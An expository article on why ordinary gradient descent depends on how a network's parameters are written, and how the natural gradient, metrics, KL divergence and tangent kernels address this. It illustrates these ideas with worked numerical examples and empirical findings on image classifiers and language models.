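# Parameterisation dependence in gradient-based learning and the natural gradient

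## Parameters, functions and ways of measuring distance

Gradient descent is the standard way to train a neural network. It changes the network's parameters, a long list of adjustable numbers, in many small steps. Each step goes in the direction that lowers the network's error most for a given distance moved, so the direction depends on how one measures distance. Ordinary gradient descent uses the straight-line distance between one list of parameters and the next. As a result, two people who write the same family of functions with different parameters can start from the same function and have different functions after a single step. The natural gradient, which Shun-ichi Amari proposed in the 1990s, instead measures distance by how much the network's predictions change.

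### One function, many parameter vectors

A network with two weights is enough to separate the parameters from what they compute. It takes a number x, multiplies it by w₁ and multiplies the result by w₂:

f(x, θ) = w₂w₁x, with θ = (w₁, w₂).

The parameter vector θ has n entries in general, and the output f(x, θ) may be a list of m numbers. The parameterisation is the map from θ to the function that the network computes.

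All the functions available to this small network are straight lines through the origin, and such a line has only one property, its slope w₁w₂. The vectors (1, 6), (2, 3) and (6, 1) therefore compute the same function, 6x. In the plane of weights, (1, 6) and (6, 1) lie about 7.1 apart. In function space, the space whose points are the functions themselves, they are the same point. (For a network whose output describes probabilities, the points of function space are predictive distributions.)

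Equal distances in the weights can also produce very different changes in the function. At (1, 6), adding 0.1 to w₁ raises the slope from 6 to 6.6, while adding 0.1 to w₂ raises it only to 6.1.

*Symmetry in Neural Network Parameter Spaces* (Zhao, Walters and Yu, 2025) catalogues richer forms of the same redundancy in large networks. If two successive layers are linear, with weight matrices W₁ and W₂, replacing W₁ with gW₁ and W₂ with W₂g⁻¹ leaves the output unchanged for any invertible matrix g. With ReLU units between the layers, which keep positive numbers and turn negative ones into zero, the output is still unchanged provided g only multiplies each unit by a positive number. Swapping two hidden units together with their weights also leaves the output unchanged. In the attention layers of transformers, the architecture behind large language models, two of the weight matrices can be changed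 together in a similar way.

These symmetries hold for every possible input. When a network is overparameterised, meaning that it has more parameters than it needs to fit its data, there are usually also many parameter changes that alter the function on some inputs but not on the training data.

### Loss, gradient and Jacobian

Training needs a measure of error. Given N training pairs (xᵢ, yᵢ), the loss L(y, z) says how far a prediction z is from the target y; for numerical targets a common choice is ½(y − z)². The training loss is the average over the data,

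h(θ) = (1/N) Σᵢ L(yᵢ, f(xᵢ, θ)).

The symbols L, h and f follow *New insights and perspectives on the natural gradient method* (Martens, 2014). The gradient ∇h(θ) is the vector of the n derivatives of h, one for each parameter. A gradient step replaces θ with θ − η∇h(θ), where the learning rate η is a small positive number that sets the size of the step.

For a given input, the Jacobian J is the m × n matrix whose entry in row i and column j is the derivative of output i with respect to parameter j. A small parameter change d changes the output by approximately Jd. By the chain rule, each training example contributes Jᵀ∇L to the parameter gradient, where ∇L is the derivative of the loss with respect to the output. For the two-weight network, J = (w₂x, w₁x), which equals (6x, x) at θ = (1, 6). The sensitivities 6 and 1 account for the slopes of 6.6 and 6.1 above.

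Suppose the training set is the single pair x = 1, y = 5. At θ = (1, 6) the prediction is 6, too high by 1, so the gradient is (6, 1). With η = 0.01 the step leads to (0.94, 5.99), and the slope falls from 6 to about 5.63. The parameters (2, 3) give the same function, but the gradient there is (3, 2). The step leads to (1.97, 2.98), and the slope falls only to about 5.87. The first step moves the slope almost three times as far towards the target as the second.

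The effect is general. *The proton structure one mode at a time* (2026) describes it in neural networks that physicists fit to particle-scattering data, where two models that realise the same function at some point in training could in principle follow different trajectories from there. The current function, the data and the learning rate are therefore not enough to determine the next function.

### Reparameterisation

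Both networks in that example used the same parameters but started from different values. A reparameterisation changes the parameters themselves. It is a smooth, invertible map ψ = φ(θ) from the old parameter vector to a new one. The set of available functions stays the same, but the parameter values that specify each function change. For example, if both weights of the small network are positive, one can store their logarithms, u = log w₁ and v = log w₂, and write the network as f(x) = e^(u+v)x. The network can still represent every line through the origin with positive slope.

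*Metrics* (Grosse, 2021), a set of lecture notes on neural-network training, gives a more everyday example, in which a linear model predicts a price from a duration in minutes. Converting the data to seconds makes every duration 60 times larger, but dividing the corresponding weight by 60 gives a model with exactly the same predictions. Practitioners also reparameterise on purpose, for instance with weight normalisation, which stores the length of a weight vector separately from its direction.

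*The Geometry of Neural Nets' Parameter Spaces Under Reparametrization* (Kristiadi, Dangel and Hennig, 2023) distinguishes reparameterisation from symmetry. A symmetry, such as the one linking (1, 6) to (2, 3), moves between points of a single parameter space with a single training loss. A reparameterisation connects two parameter spaces, each with its own formula for the loss, and the two formulas give the same value at corresponding points. The distinction matters because a method can be unaffected by reparameterisation and still have trouble with symmetries.

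*Sharp Minima Can Generalize For Deep Nets* (2017) calls the choice of parameterisation and its geometry arbitrary, because the goal of training is a prediction function, and describing the same function with different parameters doesn't change how well it predicts. This is true of any function already found, but training may find a different function under a different parameterisation.

### Metrics

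A metric is a rule for the length of a small step. It takes the form of a symmetric n × n matrix G(θ), possibly different at each θ, and the squared length of a small step d is

dᵀG(θ)d.

If G is the identity matrix I, this is Pythagoras' theorem, and the length is the ordinary Euclidean one. Most accounts of gradient descent never mention a metric. Kristiadi and colleagues observe that one is still there, but people take the metric to be the identity, drop it from the notation and then lose track of it when they change parameters. The thesis *Calibrating your confidence requires thinking of all the ways you could be wrong* (2026) likewise notes that anyone who uses the gradient has implicitly assumed a Euclidean parameter space, because the definition of steepest descent limits the Euclidean length of the step.

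We can instead measure a parameter step d by how much it changes the outputs. The step changes each output by about Jd, where J is the Jacobian of the output with respect to the parameters. The average squared change over the training inputs is therefore about dᵀGd, where G is the average of JᵀJ. *Quotient Geometry, Effective Curvature, and Implicit Bias in Simple Shallow Neural Networks* (2026) uses this metric for networks with one hidden layer and describes it as more natural for learning than the Euclidean one.

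In the two-weight network at θ = (1, 6), with x = 1 as the only input, the output-based length of the step (0.1, 0) is 0.6 and that of (0, 0.1) is 0.1, although their Euclidean lengths are equal. The step (0.01, −0.06) has output-based length zero because the two changes cancel to first order, and the slope only goes from 6 to 5.9994. Strictly speaking, a metric must give every nonzero step a positive length, so this G is not a metric, though much of the machine-learning literature uses the word anyway. Grosse mentions the problem briefly in a margin note, but it causes real difficulty in overparameterised networks.

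For larger steps, one can compare outputs directly instead of using the approximation. Grosse defines the function-space distance between two parameter vectors as the average dissimilarity of their outputs over the data. This definition does not specify how to measure dissimilarity when the outputs represent probabilities.

### KL divergence

The usual answer is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL divergence. For distributions P and Q with densities p and q it is

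KL(P‖Q) = E[log p(y) − log q(y)], with y drawn from P.

The Kullback–Leibler divergence KL(P‖Q) between two distributions P and Q is the average of log(P(x)/Q(x)) over samples x drawn from P. It is zero when the two distributions are the same and positive otherwise.

Suppose two Gaussians, or bell curves, have the same standard deviation σ and means μ and μ + 1. The normalising constants cancel in the difference of their log densities, leaving [(y − μ − 1)² − (y − μ)²]/(2σ²). Averaged over draws y from the first Gaussian, the first square is σ² + 1 and the second is σ², so the KL divergence is 1/(2σ²). This is 50 when σ = 0.1 and 0.005 when σ = 10.

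The parameter μ has moved by 1 in both cases, yet the divergences differ by a factor of 10,000. In the narrow case the means are ten standard deviations apart and the curves hardly overlap. In the broad case they are a tenth of a standard deviation apart, and it would take 10,000 independent samples to give as much evidence, on average, for telling the two distributions apart as one sample gives in the narrow case. The same rule holds in several dimensions, where *On a generalization of the Jensen-Shannon divergence and the JS-symmetrization of distances* (2019) gives the divergence between Gaussians of equal covariance as half the squared distance between their means, with distance measured in units of the spread.

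Parameter distance can even rank pairs of distributions in the wrong order. *Stochastic Variational Inference* (2012), a paper on fitting probability models to large data sets, gives an example. Two Gaussians of scale 10,000 whose means are 10 apart are almost indistinguishable, while two of scale 0.01 whose means are 0.1 apart barely overlap, even though their parameters are a hundred times closer together.

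The definition of KL divergence does not refer to parameters, so changing the parameterisation cannot change its value. For example, suppose two Gaussians have mean zero and standard deviations 1 and 10. The distance between their parameters is 9 if the parameter is the standard deviation, 99 if it is the variance and 2.3 if it is the logarithm of the standard deviation. The KL divergence from the narrow Gaussian to the broad one is 1.81 in all three cases.

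In the other direction the KL divergence is 47.2, and because of this asymmetry mathematicians call it a divergence and not a distance. Martens shows that the asymmetry fades for small steps d, where the divergence is approximately ½dᵀFd and F is the Fisher matrix. This quadratic form defines a metric, and the natural gradient is derived from F.

To apply this to a network, we can treat its output f(x, θ) as describing a predictive distribution P(y | x, θ) and average the KL divergence over inputs. A classifier's output already describes probabilities for the possible labels. If a network predicts a number, we can use that number as the mean of a Gaussian with fixed σ. The KL divergence between two parameter settings is then the average squared difference between their outputs, divided by 2σ². This matches the output-based metric of the previous section up to a constant factor. With Gaussian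 predictions, minimising the squared error is also equivalent to maximising the probability that the model gives to the training targets.

### The question and where it came from

We can measure the length of a training step by the change in θ or by the change in the function or distribution that θ defines. Which distance does a training step use, and what are the consequences of that choice?

The question arose in statistics, where C. R. Rao treated the Fisher matrix as a metric on families of probability distributions in 1945. According to the Kyoto Prize citation, *Shun-ichi Amari* (2025), Amari began to study statistical models using differential geometry in the 1980s and built this into a new field, information geometry. A 1967 paper by Amari had already proposed training networks by stochastic gradient descent, in which each step uses only one example or a few. It also showed that learning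 works if one multiplies the gradient by any positive-definite matrix.

That result left open which matrix to choose, and in 1996 Amari used geometry to propose one. *Neural Learning in Structured Parameter Spaces* wrote the squared length of a step as a quadratic form with matrix G, showed that the direction of steepest descent depends on G, and proposed the Fisher matrix as G. The fuller journal article, *Natural Gradient Works Efficiently in Learning* (Amari, 1998), became the standard reference.

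Parameterisation dependence matters for predicting what training will produce. Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026), in *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, note that researchers can record every weight and gradient during training, yet engineers still find their training methods largely by trial and error. They want a theory that predicts the course of training, partly for safety, because it is hard to regulate a technology that nobody can clearly describe. Users and regulators care about the network's behaviour, which is a fact about function space, but the training rule acts on parameters. A theory that leaves out the parameterisation would have predicted the same next step for the networks at (1, 6) and (2, 3), and would have been wrong about at least one of them.

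## Why an ordinary gradient step depends on the parameterisation

### Gradient descent as a penalised minimisation

Suppose training has reached the parameters θ and we have to choose the next step d. We want the loss h(θ + d) to be low, but we only know how the loss behaves near θ, so we also want d to be short. Grosse writes this trade-off as minimising the loss plus a penalty on distance. Solving this exactly is generally as hard as solving the original training problem, so we replace the loss with its linear approximation, h(θ) + ∇h(θ)ᵀd, which is accurate for small steps.

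If the penalty is the squared Euclidean length of the step, and we drop the constant h(θ), the quantity to minimise is

∇h(θ)ᵀd + ‖d‖²/(2η).

Its derivative with respect to d is ∇h(θ) + d/η. Setting this to zero gives

d = −η∇h(θ),

which is the ordinary gradient step. The learning rate η sets the price of distance: a large η means a small penalty and a long step.

For the two-weight network at (1, 6), the gradient was (6, 1) and η was 0.01, so the expression to minimise is 6d₁ + d₂ + 50(d₁² + d₂²). Its minimum is at (−0.06, −0.01), which is the step taken in that example. The penalty, 50(d₁² + d₂²), is the same for a change of 0.1 in either weight, although the change in w₁ moves the slope six times as far. The linear part, 6d₁ + d₂, does not depend on how distance is measured, so the choice of distance affects only the penalty.

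A different penalty gives a different method. Neyshabur, Salakhutdinov and Srebro (2015) point out in *Path-SGD* that when a step is measured by the sum of the absolute changes in the parameters, steepest descent becomes coordinate descent, which changes only the parameter with the largest derivative. At (1, 6), that method would change only w₁.

Martens gives another reading of the same formula, in which the penalised expression is a quadratic model of the loss with curvature 1/η in every direction. If 1/η is at least as large as the greatest curvature of the true loss, the step cannot increase the loss. But the loss curves much less than that in most directions, and along them the step is needlessly short. How much the loss curves in each direction depends partly on the units and coordinates of the parameters.

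### How a change of parameters changes the step

Now let someone else train the same model with new parameters γ, where θ = ζ(γ). (The function ζ is the inverse of the map φ in the earlier definition of reparameterisation.) Let J be the Jacobian of ζ, the n × n matrix of derivatives of the old parameters with respect to the new ones. The chain rule applies twice:

1. The gradient with respect to γ is Jᵀ∇h, where ∇h is still the gradient with respect to θ. The step in γ is therefore −ηJᵀ∇h.
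2. A small change in γ moves θ by J times that change. The step therefore moves θ by approximately −ηJJᵀ∇h.

A gradient step taken directly in θ changes it by −η∇h. The change of parameters multiplies the gradient by the matrix M = JJᵀ, so it acts as a preconditioner. The two steps agree for every gradient only if M is the identity, which happens when ζ does no more than rotate, reflect or shift the parameters.

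M comes from the penalty. If d is a step in θ, the squared Euclidean length of the corresponding step in γ is dᵀM⁻¹d. Both people penalise Euclidean distance, but one measures it in θ and the other in γ. Kristiadi and colleagues show that, for very small steps, the mismatch disappears if the second person uses the first person's metric, converted to the new coordinates. Standard software converts the gradient but not the metric.

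Grosse calls gradient descent the mathematical equivalent of a type error and illustrates this with units. In a model that predicts dollars from minutes and feet, one weight is in dollars per minute and the other in dollars per foot. For the units in the update to match, the learning rate would need units of ($/min)² for the first weight and ($/ft)² for the second, and a single number cannot have both. If the derivative for the first weight is 2 and the learning rate is 0.01, the weight falls by 0.02. If time is measured in seconds instead, the weight is a sixtieth of its old value and its derivative is 120, so it falls by 1.2. In the old units that is a fall of 72, which is 3,600 times the original step. Here J = 60 and M = 60².

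When there is only one parameter and J is constant, changing the learning rate can correct for the reparameterisation. *Accelerating Natural Gradient with Higher-Order Invariance*, a 2018 overview of work on the natural gradient, rewrites the slope θ of a linear regression as 2μ. At the same learning rate, a gradient step in μ moves the slope four times as far as a step in θ, so dividing the learning rate by four undoes the effect.

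With several parameters, M can stretch some directions more than others, and no single learning rate corrects that. Sohl-Dickstein (2012), in *The Natural Gradient by Analogy to Signal Whitening*, fits a two-dimensional Gaussian whose means are 3θ₁ + θ₂/3 and θ₁/3. Training starts at θ = (1, −1), and the optimum is (0, 0). The first gradient step is proportional to (−8.1, −0.9), so it lowers θ₂ when it should raise it. If the two means were the parameters, the step would point straight at the optimum. The example uses a deliberately bad parameterisation, so it doesn't show how much harm the usual ones do.

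### Probability and log-odds

A one-parameter model shows what happens when J is not constant. It gives probability p = 0.1 to the outcome that occurred, and the loss is −log p.

If p itself is the parameter, the derivative of the loss is −1/p = −10. A gradient step raises p by 10η.

The other common choice is the log-odds, z = log(p/(1 − p)). The derivative of p with respect to z is p(1 − p) = 0.09, so the derivative of the loss with respect to z is −10 × 0.09 = −0.9. The step raises z by 0.9η, which for small η raises p by about 0.09 × 0.9η = 0.081η. With the same model, data and learning rate, the increase in p is now about 120 times smaller, because it is multiplied by M = 0.09² = 0.0081.

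A learning rate about 120 times larger would make up the difference at p = 0.1, but not elsewhere:

| Current p | Rise in p if p is the parameter | Rise in p if the log-odds are | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2η | 0.125η | 16 |
| 0.1 | 10η | 0.081η | 123 |
| 0.01 | 100η | 0.0098η | about 10,200 |

The two parameterisations rank the cases in opposite orders. The probability rises most where the model was most wrong if the parameter is p, but least there if the parameter is the log-odds.

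Neither behaviour is better in every respect. With p as the parameter and η = 0.1, one step takes p from 0.1 to 1.1, which is not a probability. With the log-odds z as the parameter, the same learning rate takes p to 0.108, and no step in z of any size can take p outside the range from 0 to 1. Grosse notes that neural networks for binary classification commonly use the log-odds, with the last layer producing z and the logistic function turning it into p.

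### What the step does to the outputs

So far the comparison has been between steps in parameters. We can also follow the step all the way to the network's outputs. Write J(x) for the Jacobian of the output on input x with respect to the parameters, and ∇Lᵢ for the loss gradient in the output on training example i. A gradient step is then

d = −(η/N) Σᵢ J(xᵢ)ᵀ∇Lᵢ.

The output on any input x changes by approximately J(x)d, which equals

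−(η/N) Σᵢ K(x, xᵢ)∇Lᵢ, with K(x, x′) = J(x)J(x′)ᵀ.

The outputs change by approximately −η times K, the tangent kernel, times the gradient of the loss with respect to the outputs. Jacot, Gabriel and Hongler (2018) introduced the kernel under that name in *Neural Tangent Kernel*. *Globally Convergent Variational Inference* (2025) gives a compact derivation for continuous time, where the approximation becomes exact.

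For a network with one output, K(x, x′) is the dot product of two vectors of derivatives. If it is positive, a step that raises the output on x′ also raises the output on x. If it is zero, training on x′ leaves the output on x unchanged to first order. The same holds when x is outside the training set, so the kernel also determines how a step changes predictions on new data.

In the formula, the loss gradient ∇L depends only on the current outputs and the targets, so it is the same for every parameterisation. The parameterisation enters only through K. If we change parameters as in the previous section, K(x, x′) becomes J(x)MJ(x′)ᵀ. In the probability example, with p as the output, K is 1 if the parameter is p and 0.0081 if it is the log-odds.

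Jacot and colleagues use this separation to analyse training in function space. Squared error is convex in the outputs, though usually not in the weights. But the kernel K depends on the weights, so it normally changes during training. They prove that, under mild conditions on the network, K stays constant during training in the limit of infinitely wide hidden layers. The outputs then follow a linear differential equation under squared error. In a network of ordinary width, the initial kernel gives the first step but not necessarily the later ones.

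### Different weights for the same function

For the two-weight network f = w₂w₁x at x = 1, the tangent kernel is

K = w₁² + w₂².

The weights (1, 1) and (10, 0.1) both give f = x. The kernel is 2 in the first case and 100.01 in the second, so a small gradient step changes the output about fifty times as much in the second network.

Suppose the target at x = 1 is 2, and η = 0.01. The balanced network moves from (1, 1) to (1.01, 1.01), and its slope rises from 1 to about 1.02. The unbalanced network moves from (10, 0.1) to (10.001, 0.2), and its slope rises from 1 to 2.0002, almost exactly the target. But at η = 0.03, the unbalanced network's slope would overshoot to about 4, twice as far from the target as at the start, while the balanced network's slope would rise only to about 1.06.

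This case is a symmetry within one parameter space, whereas the probability example was a change of parameters. Both affect gradient descent because it uses Euclidean distance between parameter vectors, and neither operation preserves that distance.

The imbalance persists during training. *Get rich quick* (Kunin, Raventós and colleagues, 2024) solves a slightly more general version of this network exactly and shows that the difference between the squared sizes of the layers never changes if both layers have the same learning rate and the steps are infinitely small. Here w₁² − w₂² stays at 0 for the balanced network and at 99.99 for the unbalanced one. By the time the slope reaches 2, the balanced weights are about (1.41, 1.41) and the kernel has doubled to 4. The unbalanced weights are about (10.00, 0.20) and the kernel has risen only from 100.01 to 100.07, so this network behaves almost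 like a model that is linear in its parameters.

Neyshabur and colleagues tested the effect in larger networks, with two hidden layers of 4,000 ReLU units each, on four image datasets. They made unbalanced copies of the networks by choosing 2,000 hidden units at random, multiplying the weights into each unit by a large factor and dividing the weights out of it by the same factor. The copies computed the same functions as the originals. Stochastic gradient descent did far worse on the copies, in many cases with errors too high to fit on the published plots. AdaGrad, which adjusts each parameter's step size separately, also did far worse.

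"Path-SGD: Path-Normalized Optimization in Deep Neural Networks" traces the failure to the way gradients scale. If one makes a weight ten times smaller and compensates elsewhere, its gradient becomes ten times larger, but the two networks would stay equivalent only if its update became ten times smaller. The paper's method, Path-SGD, divides the gradient of each weight by a quantity computed from the other weights on the paths through it. In the two-weight network, that means dividing the gradient for w₁ by w₂² and the gradient for w₂ by w₁². With η = 0.01, the unbalanced network then moves to (10.1, 0.101), and its slope is 1.0201, the same as the balanced network's. In the image experiments, the training curves for balanced and unbalanced starts also coincided.

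Nobody would choose to start training from weights as lopsided as these, but the same redundancy appears in a common way of adapting language models. Low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, leaves a large weight matrix fixed and adds to it the product Z = ABᵀ of two thin matrices, which are the only part that training changes. Many pairs (A, B) give the same Z. If Q is the gradient of the loss with respect to Z, a gradient step on both factors changes Z by approximately

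−η(QBBᵀ + AAᵀQ).

Multiplying A by 10 and dividing B by 10 leaves Z unchanged, but makes the first term 100 times smaller and the second 100 times larger. *LoRA Done RITE* (2024) shows that most optimisers commonly used for LoRA depend on the parameterisation even under a simple rescaling like this. *AltLoRA* (2025) avoids this dependence by projecting onto the column spaces of the factors, which are the same for every pair of factors that gives the same update matrix.

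### Parameterisations chosen for gradient descent

Since gradient descent depends on the parameterisation, one can choose a parameterisation that helps it. Jacot and colleagues do this by dividing the weights entering each layer by √k, where k is the number of units that feed the layer, and starting with correspondingly larger weights. This leaves the set of available functions unchanged, but gives J = 1/√k for the weights, so M = 1/k. They also multiply the biases by 0.1. At k = 100, M is 0.01 for both weights and biases, which fits their remark that a learning rate of 1.0 in their networks behaves like 0.01 in an ordinary network of width 100.

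Kristiadi and colleagues object to calling these two forms reparameterisations of each other. In their framework, a reparameterisation transforms the metric along with the parameters and leaves the tangent kernel unchanged, so they count these as different architectures with different learning rates and starting distributions. At a fixed width, the calculations are the same under either description.

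Weight normalisation goes further, because its effect changes during training. Salimans and Kingma (2016), in *Weight Normalization*, start from the observation that some ways of writing a network are much easier to optimise than others. They replace each weight vector w with

w = g v/‖v‖,

where the number g is the length of w and the vector v sets its direction. Gradient descent then acts on g and v. Earlier methods had rescaled the weights after each step but still took the gradient with respect to w, so they lacked the effect described next.

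The JJᵀ rule shows what this does. For a change of w along its current direction, M multiplies the gradient by 1, so the step is the ordinary one. For a change of direction, M multiplies it by g²/‖v‖². If ‖v‖ is ten times g, the direction of w turns 100 times more slowly than it would under ordinary gradient descent. (Strictly, the map from (g, v) to w is not invertible, because the length of v has no effect on w, but the rule does not need invertibility.)

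The length of v has no effect on the function, so the gradient with respect to v is always perpendicular to v, and by Pythagoras' theorem every step makes v longer. A step a tenth as long as v lengthens it by about 0.5%, and a step as long as v by 41%. So if the learning rate is too high, ‖v‖ grows quickly and the factor g²/‖v‖² falls until the steps are a reasonable size. *Optimization Theory for ReLU Neural Networks Trained with Normalization Layers* (2020) attributes the growth to the combination of perpendicular gradients and finite steps. With infinitely small steps, v would keep its length. The argument is exact for plain gradient descent, and Salimans and Kingma found qualitatively the same behaviour with Adam, an optimiser that adapts the step size of each parameter. They report that networks with weight normalisation work with a much wider range of learning rates.

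Batch normalisation has a related effect. It subtracts the mean from the input to each unit and divides by the standard deviation, both measured over the current batch. In a single layer whose input features are uncorrelated, with mean zero and variance one, the standard deviation equals ‖v‖ and the result is the same as weight normalisation. *Accelerating Natural Gradient with Higher-Order Invariance* describes batch, layer and weight normalisation as special parameterisations that help gradient methods. This description is incomplete for batch normalisation, because during training the output for one example also depends on the other examples in the batch, which adds noise.

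Salimans and Kingma compared the methods on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small images, using Adam and starting all versions from matching parameters. They chose the best of four learning rates for each version. Weight and batch normalisation both lowered the training error much faster than the ordinary parameterisation. Batch normalisation made slightly more progress per pass through the data early on, but each pass took about 16% longer. After 200 passes, the test error was 8.46% with weight normalisation and 8.43% with the ordinary parameterisation, so the faster training did not make the network more accurate. Batch normalisation reached 8.05%, and weight normalisation combined with subtracting the batch mean reached 7.31%. Salimans and Kingma suggest that noise from the batch statistics accounts for part of these gains.

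A plausible change of parameters does not always help. They also tried storing the logarithm of g, which makes it easy for the length of a weight vector to vary over many orders of magnitude. Test performance was about the same, and training was slightly slower.

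## How far parameter distance and function distance diverge in trained networks

The examples so far had two weights or deliberately unbalanced weights. How far parameter distance and function distance diverge in ordinary training is an empirical question. Benjamin, Rolnick and Kording (2018), in *Measuring and Regularizing Networks in Function Space*, pointed out that most methods rely on parameter distance, although nobody had tested how good a proxy it is for function distance.

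They define the L² distance between two functions f and g by

‖f − g‖² = E[|f(x) − g(x)|²],

where the average runs over inputs x from the data distribution. To estimate it, one runs both networks on the same batch of examples and averages the squared differences between their outputs. A few hundred examples were enough to get most of these distances to within a few percent, though the distance between successive epochs (passes through the training data) needed nearly 1,000.

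### An image classifier at three scales

The main experiment trained a convolutional network with four convolutional and two fully connected layers on CIFAR-10. The function distance used the network's class probabilities. Benjamin and colleagues compared it with the Euclidean distance between parameter vectors at three scales:

- Between single updates, the two distances rose and fell together late in training, but less so early on, when the network was learning fastest.
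- Between successive epochs, they were negatively correlated for most of training. Epochs in which the parameters moved further tended to be epochs in which the function moved less.
- Measured from initialisation, both distances grew together, but the relationship between them changed as training went on.

At every scale, the same parameter distance corresponded to a larger function distance early in training than later. The ratio of function distance to parameter distance fell, then levelled off near epoch 60, about when the test error stopped improving. The network was still moving in both parameter space and function space at that point.

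The softmax layer, which turns the network's raw outputs into probabilities, may account for part of the fall. The same change in raw outputs moves the probabilities much less once a classifier is confident, as with the log-odds earlier.

Without batch normalisation, the parameters had to change more to produce function changes of the same size. When weight decay, which shrinks the weights a little at each step, was also removed, the function distance between epochs grew during training instead of shrinking. The ratio between the two distances changed over training in all these versions. It also changed in a network trained on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, where most of the movement in function space happened in the first epoch.

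Benjamin and colleagues also trained a network from three random initialisations on 5,000 CIFAR-10 images. The three runs started far apart in parameter space and moved further apart, but they started at almost the same point in function space, where they followed nearly the same path and separated only late in training. All three fitted the training images perfectly and classified about 50% of the test images correctly.

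Three runs of one small network are weak evidence for a shared path, but a later and much broader comparison also suggests one. *The Training Process of Many Deep Networks Explores the Same Low-Dimensional Manifold* (2023) tracked the predictions of networks with different architectures, sizes, optimisers and initialisations. Their paths all lay close to one low-dimensional surface in the space of predictions. Networks with different architectures took distinguishable paths, while optimiser details made little difference.

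### Language models

Language models trained with different random seeds also follow a similar path early in training. Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel (2025), in *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds*, studied Pythia, a family of models with public checkpoints from throughout training. They took five models at each of five sizes, from 14 million to 410 million parameters, that differed only in random seed, and measured the average KL divergence between their predictions for the next token (a word or part of a word).

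All the models start close to the uniform distribution, which gives every token the same probability. Between about steps 16 and 256 they become more alike, as they learn how common each token is. They then diverge sharply until about step 2,000, as each learns to use context in a different way. After that they slowly become more alike again. The larger models do this faster, and the smallest models finish training about as far apart as they began.

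Benjamin and colleagues saw the shared start and the later separation, but no reconvergence. Reconvergence is also uneven in the language models, which finish further apart on rare tokens than they started.

Kishino, Takase and colleagues (2025) come closest to comparing the two distances in *Establishing a Scale for Kullback-Leibler Divergence in Language Models Across Various Settings*. They used Pythia models with 410 million to 6.9 billion parameters and estimated KL divergence from each model's log-probabilities for the same 10,000 texts. Between steps 120,000 and 130,000, the squared distance between weight vectors grew roughly in proportion to the number of steps, as it does in a random walk, while the KL divergence grew roughly as the number of steps to the power 0.2. Over ten times as many steps, the squared weight distance therefore grew about tenfold, but the KL divergence grew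 only by a factor of about 1.6.

The exponent for KL divergence rose with model size, from 0.15 in the smallest model to 0.33 in the largest, so the gap was narrower in larger models. Kishino and colleagues suggest that the weights drift among many settings that give nearly the same predictions, but they call their analysis of the causes preliminary.

So the two distances diverge in language models too. It is less clear whether the ratio of function distance to parameter distance falls over training, as it did in the image classifier. The KL divergence between checkpoints 1,000 steps apart was typically 0.05 to 0.1 bits per byte of text early in training and 0.01 to 0.05 later. The function therefore changes more slowly as training proceeds, but the ratio falls only if the weights do not slow down as much.

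The kind of training matters even more than the stage. *What a Weight Update Buys* (2026) compares the KL divergence that a stage of training produces with the KL divergence from a random weight change of the same size, and calls the ratio leverage:

| Stage | Leverage |
|---|---|
| Long stretches of pretraining | about 1 |
| Supervised fine-tuning on example answers | about 5 |
| Reinforcement learning | 400 to 1,500 |
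| Direct preference optimisation, which uses pairs of better and worse answers | 400 to 23,000 |

For small steps, KL divergence grows with the square of the step length, so a step with a leverage of 400 is about 20 times as long in function space as a random step. Direct preference optimisation moved the weights of released models by only 0.01% to 0.1% of their norm, while a stretch of pretraining moved them by about a third. Judged by weight distance alone, preference training would seem to have hardly changed the models.

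These differences are possible because a few directions in parameter space affect the outputs far more than the rest. *Mode Dynamics* (2026) finds that a few patterns of parameter movement account for most of the change in outputs, and these need not be the patterns with the most movement. In a controlled task, suppressing the patterns with the largest effect on the outputs during training reduced accuracy on held-out data, while suppressing others with the same amount of movement did not.

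Models with similar weights still make similar predictions. *Mapping 1,000+ Language Models via the Log-Likelihood Vector* (2025) blended the weights of three related 7-billion-parameter models in 36 proportions. The resulting grid in weight space mapped continuously onto a grid in the space of predictions.

Weight distance can also be informative in small networks. In *The Butterfly Effect*, Kwok, Altıntaş and colleagues (2025) made tiny changes to one of two identical networks and then trained both in the same way. They measured the loss barrier, which is how far the loss rises along the straight line between the two trained weight vectors. A greater weight distance reliably went with a higher barrier in small image classifiers, but there was little or no correlation in fine-tuned language models. This is only indirect evidence about function space, because the barrier is not a distance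 between outputs.

### Which distance predicts forgetting

Training on a new task often makes a model worse at old ones, which gives a practical test of the different distances. Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025), in *RL's Razor*, trained a small network on images of digits and clothing, fine-tuned it on the digits alone and measured how much it forgot about the clothing. They then fitted a quadratic curve to predict forgetting from each of several distances between the original and the fine-tuned network. R² is the share of the variation that the curve accounts for:

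| Distance | R² |
|---|---|
| KL divergence between outputs | 0.96 |
| L² distance between outputs | 0.56 |
| Weight change, weighted by the Fisher matrix | 0.58 |
| Sum of absolute weight changes | 0.34 |

KL divergence predicted forgetting far better than any measure of weight change. But the L² distance, which also compares outputs, did no better than the Fisher-weighted weight change, so the choice of function-space distance matters. The L² distance is the same for a rise in probability from 0.5 to 0.51 as for a rise from 0.001 to 0.011. With two possible outcomes, the KL divergence is almost 40 times larger in the second case.

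The relationship between KL divergence and forgetting is weaker in language models, where Shenfeld and colleagues report an R² of 0.71. *Retaining by Doing* (2025) found a correlation of only 0.52 across its models, methods and datasets, or an R² of about 0.27 for a linear fit. In its results, a larger KL divergence did not always mean more forgetting.

### Flat and sharp minima

A well-known idea about why networks generalise also depends on parameter distance. A minimum of the loss is flat if the loss stays low in a wide region of parameter space around it, and sharp if the loss rises steeply as the parameters move away from it. Hochreiter and Schmidhuber argued in the 1990s that flat minima should generalise better, and later experiments often found that flatness correlated with better generalisation.

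The usual measures of sharpness come from the Hessian H, the matrix of second derivatives of the loss with respect to the parameters. They include its largest eigenvalue, its trace (the sum of the eigenvalues) and its determinant (their product).

*Sharp Minima Can Generalize For Deep Nets* gives two arguments against these measures, one of which uses symmetry. Suppose the two-weight network must fit the single pair x = 1, y = 6 under squared error. Every pair of weights with w₁w₂ = 6 is a minimum, and the Hessian there has eigenvalues 0 and w₁² + w₂². The largest eigenvalue is 13 at (2, 3), 37 at (1, 6) and about 360,000 at (0.01, 600), although the function is 6x in all three cases.

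The same rescaling works in ReLU networks. Dinh and colleagues prove that for any minimum with a nonzero Hessian, there are others that compute the same function and are arbitrarily sharp. In deeper networks, many eigenvalues can be large at once. The volume of the low-loss region doesn't distinguish flat minima from sharp ones, because it is infinite for every minimum where no layer's weights are all zero.

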